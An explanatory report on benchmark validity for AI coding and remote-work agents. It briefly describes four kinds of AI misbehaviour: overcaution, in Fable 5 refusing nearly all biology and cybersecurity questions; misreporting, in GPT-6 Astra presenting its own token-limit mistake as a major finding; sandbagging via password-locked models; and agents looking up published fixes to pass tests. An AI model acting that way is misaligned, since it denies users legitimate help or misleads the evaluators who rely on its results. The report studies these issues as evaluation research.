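To check a repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than asking someone to read the new instructions, because a reader who knows the answer can easily overlook a missing detail.

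In one task, vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws, had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it couldn't read an application's name, it had to use the folder name without the ending `.app` to pass the hidden test (`Sample` for `Sample.app`). The instructions didn't say to drop the ending, and all four agent setups failed. After the engineers added that detail, all five systems in the comparison solved the task. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18 repaired tasks that every setup had failed.

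### A harder subset of 51 tasks

The Hard split helps V2 distinguish between systems below the very top. A task was a candidate if at least two of five model families had failed it. Expert reviewers removed three of the 54 candidates, leaving 51. Scores range from 52.9% to 98.0% on these tasks, compared with 87.2% to 99.4% on the full set.

The difference is clearest between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra solves 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solves 30, but they do about equally well on the other 591 tasks. Because most of the tasks are easy for both models, their scores on the full benchmark differ by only two percentage points.

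The Hard split doesn't reliably rank the best systems. Opus 5 leads Astra by almost 8 points, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 51. Their 95% intervals overlap, at about 90% to 99.7% for Opus 5 and about 79% to 96% for Astra. To rank the leaders, evaluators would need tasks that the leaders often fail, and V2 has almost none.

The "hard" label also reflects how models performed when the tasks were selected, not necessarily how difficult the programming is. The engineers edited the instructions for 39 of the 51 tasks after choosing them. Some tasks may have qualified as hard only because the original instructions left out something the tests required.

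A nearly saturated benchmark is still useful. Dan and colleagues point out that most systems in everyday use are smaller or cheaper than the leaders, and V2 still distinguishes between many of them. A company can also use such a benchmark to check new versions of a coding product. If the new version fails a task that all recent systems solve, the change has probably broken something.

### Were the earlier gains mostly inflation?

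Scores rose after Dan and colleagues removed the weakly tested tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and blocked network access. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the revised benchmark, V2, while Anthropic had reported 79.2%, or about 579 of 731 tasks, on the original. If the earlier rise from 23.3% to 80.3% had come mostly from weak tests and copied fixes, scores should have fallen after these changes.

Removing 89 tasks can't account for all of this increase. Even if Opus 5 had failed all of them, its 579 successes would be only 90.2% of the remaining 642. The rest of the increase must come from the repairs or from differences in how the two teams ran the model. If the 89 removed tasks are counted as failures, the 638 tasks Opus 5 solved in V2 are still 87% of the original 731, which is higher than the best score OpenAI cited for the old version.

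So by the end of those eight months or soon after, the best models could complete most of these tasks without looking up the answers. This is strong evidence against the view that their high scores were mostly an illusion. It is weaker evidence of how much models improved, because Dan and colleagues didn't run any 2025 models on V2. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Deng and colleagues released the original benchmark, and broken tasks must have caused some of its failures. If GPT-5 could solve 60% of V2, the improvement from GPT-5 to Opus 5 would be about 39 points, compared with 57 on the old benchmark.

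Even so, some old scores were badly inflated. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking access to the answers turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 results changed the other way. The V2 scores also don't rule out misattribution, since a better harness or a larger budget could have produced part of the rise.

A model may remember the fix for a benchmark task from its training, because the fixes are public and older than the models. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, eight months after SWE-Bench Pro came out. Closing the network stops an agent from looking up a fix but doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

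The repairs offer some evidence that models weren't simply reciting the fixes. An agent that remembered the vuls fix in full would have known to drop `.app`, yet no setup passed that task until that requirement was added to the instructions. The same applies to the other 17 repaired tasks that every setup had failed. But these are the tasks where memory is least likely to have helped. A model may remember other fixes much better, or remember enough of a project to find the right file quickly.

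Newly written tasks avoid the problem. DeepSWE uses such tasks, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scores 68.8% on it, about 31 points below its V2 score. Memory may explain part of that gap, but DeepSWE's tasks are also much larger, with reference solutions that average 668 lines according to Datacurve. A fairer comparison would use new tasks of the same size and kind as those in V2, with equally careful instructions and tests.

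## Whether a higher score means more ability

A score can mislead people about what a model can do even when the tasks are sound and the developer is honest. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI patches that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have merged fewer than half of them.

People also disagree about whether a score should measure the ability of the model alone or of the model with its tools, because an interpreter lets a model do things it can't do otherwise.

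### The model alone or the model with its tools

Some evaluators want to know what a model can do by itself. A tool can do the work a test is meant to measure, as Python did on the AIME problem about sums of cubes.

Others reply that almost nobody uses a coding model without tools. Programmers give it a command line, so a score without one measures a product they would never use. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have another reason to include tools. Someone who wants to misuse a model will give it a command line, since that is easy to do, so a test without one makes the model look safer than it is. But the argument doesn't justify every tool, such as web access that lets a model look up published fixes.

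The phrase "by itself" is also hard to define. Written reasoning does some of what a code interpreter does, though few people would call it a tool. If a model learned to rely on a terminal in training, testing it without one may not reveal its underlying ability.

### METR's guidelines for elicitation

Elicitation means getting the best performance possible from a model before judging what it can do. METR published guidelines for it in 2024, mainly for tests of whether a model could carry out long tasks without human help. They are meant to estimate what the model could do after moderate further work by someone else. A thief could retrain a stolen model, and users of a public one will try far more prompts than any evaluator can. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks.

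The evaluator reads the failures on a development set of tasks and improves the model or harness until the main problems are gone or new kinds of failure keep appearing. The evaluator then runs the model on a separate test set and sorts the remaining failures into three types.

| METR's term | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | The harness cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
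| Tradeoff | Easy to fix here, but the fix could do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or let it stand after a reasonable effort on the development set |
| Real failure | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical concept | Let it stand |

A failure caused by a missing interpreter is spurious under this scheme, because METR treats a command line with visible output as part of the minimum setup. If the model has a command line but does a long calculation without running code, METR calls that a tradeoff. The evaluator could tell the model to use code, but a blunt instruction might make it write programs for questions that don't need them. If the task leaves no way to use code, weak arithmetic is a real failure.

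Some failures remain even when a model can run its code in an interpreter. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the results of its failed tests and still couldn't repair its patch. More test runs would not have helped, so the failure seems to reflect a lack of ability.

On this view, an estimate of what the gpt-oss models can do should include the hundreds of rating points they gained from using a terminal. The same applies to part of LangChain's gain from tuning its harness. METR lists submitting unchecked work with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, and this was the most common problem LangChain found. A gain from a better harness may therefore show that the old score understated the model's ability.

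Spurious failures can be hard to distinguish from real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved far more Brainfuck problems once researchers gave it working code for generating the programs. That code is useless for almost any other task, so the model's earlier failures weren't spurious by METR's definition. But a user who found the same code online would also get the higher performance.

METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses. When it published them, it hadn't used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the three types of failure behave as expected. It suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluator can't bring out the hidden ability, the procedure is too weak.

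### One model, three readers

A researcher, a buyer and a safety evaluator can use the same results table to answer different questions, and no single score is enough to answer them all.

| Reader | Question | Most useful score |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher tracking models | Has the model itself improved? | Old and new models with the same tools, harness and budget |
| Buyer | Will this product do our work? | The product at its normal settings and price, on the buyer's own tasks |
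| Safety evaluator | What could someone get this model to do? | The best result after serious elicitation |

These differences were unusually easy to see with Claude Fable 5. When it came out, Anthropic's safeguards screened every prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, but evaluators using the API got a refusal unless they turned on the same fallback.

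The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the science quiz. Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions its filter flagged, and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. For a buyer, the more useful score is the one that matches their own setup. Neither score gives a researcher a clean measure of Fable 5, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second mostly reflects the filter's refusals. A safety evaluator needs to test Fable 5 without the filter, since a thief or a clever user might get around it.

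The filter hardly mattered on most other subjects. On Vals AI's overall index, the two ways of counting gave 75.1% and 74.9%.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

The buyer also needs to know whether a passing patch is good enough to use. METR studied this by recruiting two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

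The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from people. They worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They couldn't run the project's tests, but they knew the patches had passed an automated check.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them years before. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%. Of the models' 475 attempts, 56% passed the hidden tests, and the merge rate was 34.9 points lower, at about 21%. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives 31%, roughly 25 points below the benchmark score of 56%. METR's own calculation gives a gap of 24.2 points.

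Even after this adjustment, maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass. METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That rate comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would make the gap about 18 to 30 points.

The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Benchmark scores and maintainers' judgments can also differ on how much a model has improved. Claude Opus 4 passed the hidden tests on 60 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality, which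 the hidden tests don't measure.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise a patch after the first review, and the human patches in the study were the final versions. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. But METR also helped the agents by deleting their leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

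METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than that, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

There is little evidence that the gap is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

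The study used models from 2025 or earlier. FrontierCode tests newer models against a similar standard, using criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for a mergeable patch. Cognition reports scores for six models on two versions of FrontierCode. The second version's reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and its criteria require more thorough work.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change |
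|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

These percentages are average marks, with zero for any patch that fails an essential criterion, so they don't give the share of patches a maintainer would merge. All six models scored within 8 points of each other on the old version, but their scores span 22 points on the new one, where SWE-2 fell from third place to last.

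Harder tasks would lower every model's score, but they alone don't explain why SWE-2's score fell more than twice as much as GPT-6 Astra's. Some models may have been better suited to the old version than to this kind of work in general. Or Opus 5.5 and Astra may have been much stronger all along, and the old tasks were too small to show it. Either way, anyone choosing a model by its version 1.1 score would have thought the choice hardly mattered.

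### Why benchmarks agree with each other

Models that do well on one benchmark rarely do badly on another, as they often would if scores mostly reflected tricks that work on only one benchmark. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

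Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. For *n* models without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's places on the two benchmarks. Identical orderings give 1, and unrelated ones average 0. Suppose two benchmarks rank the same five models. The third-placed model on one comes first on the other, the first two each drop a place, and the last two stay where they are. The squared differences add up to 6, so *ρ* is 0.7.

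However, two random orderings of five models would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, and Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. It also warns that release dates raise the correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of whether benchmarks agree on models released in the same month, the comparison most buyers care about.

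Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. One such sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker pattern distinguishes models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. The models that fit it best were all Claude models.

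Which model leads can depend on the field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or they may have many separate abilities that developers all work on because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases. But a better coding score would predict better results on tasks nobody has trained for if models have a single ability, and little beyond the skills developers have worked on if they have many. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents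 and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Correlations also can't detect inflation that affects every model. Suppose five models can solve 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of new tasks, and all of them score 15 points higher on a public benchmark because they were trained on its format. The order is the same, so the rank correlation between benchmark scores and real ability is still 1.

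If newer models have had more practice, the benchmark will also make progress look faster than it is. The ranking would still be right if the newer models really are better. Newer models had this sort of practice advantage in the tests by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

An automated judge can rank AI models much as people do and still score them too high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, where people compare an AI's work on freelance projects with a professional's. The researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, it accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, two to three times the 6.3% and 8.3% that people accepted. Its ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

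### From bug fixes to freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a much broader test than any coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and software development. The professionals who did them spent more than 6,000 hours and earned more than $140,000. An agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's.

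In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic reports 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Better models may account for only part of this rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety switched to Claude Code and Codex and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Agents could use up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The researchers say this loop improved results, but they didn't run the 2025 agents in the new setup, so nobody knows how much the setup added.

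The recent 23-point jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to explain that way. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.1 scores 17.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Unless the setups differed greatly, most of the jump came from the model.

Fable 5.1 also solves 99.1% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Its 17.9% on remote-work projects shows that a near-perfect score on repository tasks doesn't make a model a near-perfect remote worker, but not that the coding score is inflated. Bug fixes don't represent projects such as ring design or animated advertisements, so the gap isn't evidence that coding skill fails to transfer. A model that programs very well can fail at such projects because it interprets images poorly or handles a drawing program badly.

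Models succeeded about as often on projects that took professionals a long time as on short ones, so project length doesn't seem to explain the low scores. An agent can fail at transcribing music that a professional transcribes quickly, yet it finishes in minutes coding work that takes a person hours.

Epoch AI's test of its own office work has a similar mix, with 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but that the work on every task would have needed revision or a fresh start if an employee had handed it in.

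The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. When Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about what those models could do. A coding test would not have caught the mistake, because Astra's code worked.

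Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Leaving the task out makes the models look slightly less capable than they are. Hong's November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that the newest models still didn't meet the standard for employees.

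### Rebuilding a whole program

MirrorCode is a better comparison for coding benchmarks because every task is programming. Epoch AI and METR built it to find the largest software project that AI can complete alone. An agent can run an existing program and read its documentation, but can't see its source code. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. The 25 programs to be reproduced include Unix utilities, encryption tools and software for biologists.

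According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Another attempt, on one of the largest programs, ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, which is too little to reveal this ability. This supports Becker's argument that such tests give AI too little labour.

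The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that when MirrorCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Models released since the launch probably do better.

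The gap between Opus 4.7's 56% on MirrorCode and the near-perfect scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 suggests that large projects are much harder for agents than small repairs, but some of the gap comes from the grading. A MirrorCode solution must pass every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tests, it would pass all of them only 37% of the time. The best gotree attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they count as failures, although Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect. Opus 4.7 is also older than the leading systems in the V2 comparison.

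MirrorCode is easier than ordinary software work in one way. Agents can run the original program whenever they are unsure what the new one should do, while a developer with a vague request from a customer has no such program to consult. Agents can also check their code against the visible tests as often as they like, though Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of the tests hidden to stop them from simply storing the expected outputs. MirrorCode therefore shows that models can build large programs from a precise description, but not how well they do when the description is poor.

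The original programs are public, so models may have seen the source code in training. But agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no sign of remembering, and failed on some that the models seemed to remember. Epoch AI concludes that memory wasn't the main reason for the successes but may have helped.

### Which way to err in safety decisions

Coding scores also affect decisions about whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI uses evaluation results to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling models with dangerous abilities. The company warns that faulty benchmarks can distort safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It says they can also lead researchers to work on the wrong problems.

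Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 35% without a terminal and 55% with one. An evaluator who tests it without a terminal will clear it for release without the safeguards, and any attacker who adds a terminal will have the more dangerous system. Too small a budget or tests that reject correct solutions can cause the same mistake.

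If a score overstates a dangerous ability, the company may delay a harmless model or restrict it needlessly. This is usually less serious than understating the ability, but it can still harm users. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, which many people have good reasons to ask.

Overestimating an agent's ability is more dangerous than underestimating it when a company is deciding how far to trust the agent. A company that sees a score of 95% on a coding benchmark might let the agent merge its own patches without review. If maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests, bad code will enter the company's products. An inflated score can therefore be a cautious estimate for one decision about a model but a risky one for another.

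METR's guidelines are designed to favour a high score. Evaluators correct spurious failures, may not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total, and need specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a task on which the model did well. This suits a test for dangerous abilities, but the resulting score would poorly predict how often an ordinary user gets a good patch.

If a model does badly after serious elicitation, the evaluator has some evidence that it lacks the ability. If it solves nearly every task, the test is saturated and shows only the minimum the model can do. A safety case that depends on the model being unable to do something then needs a harder test.

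Even a low score depends on how hard the evaluators tried to raise it. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and recommends that a second team try to do so. LangChain raised its score without changing the model, which shows how much of a model's performance an ordinary setup can miss.
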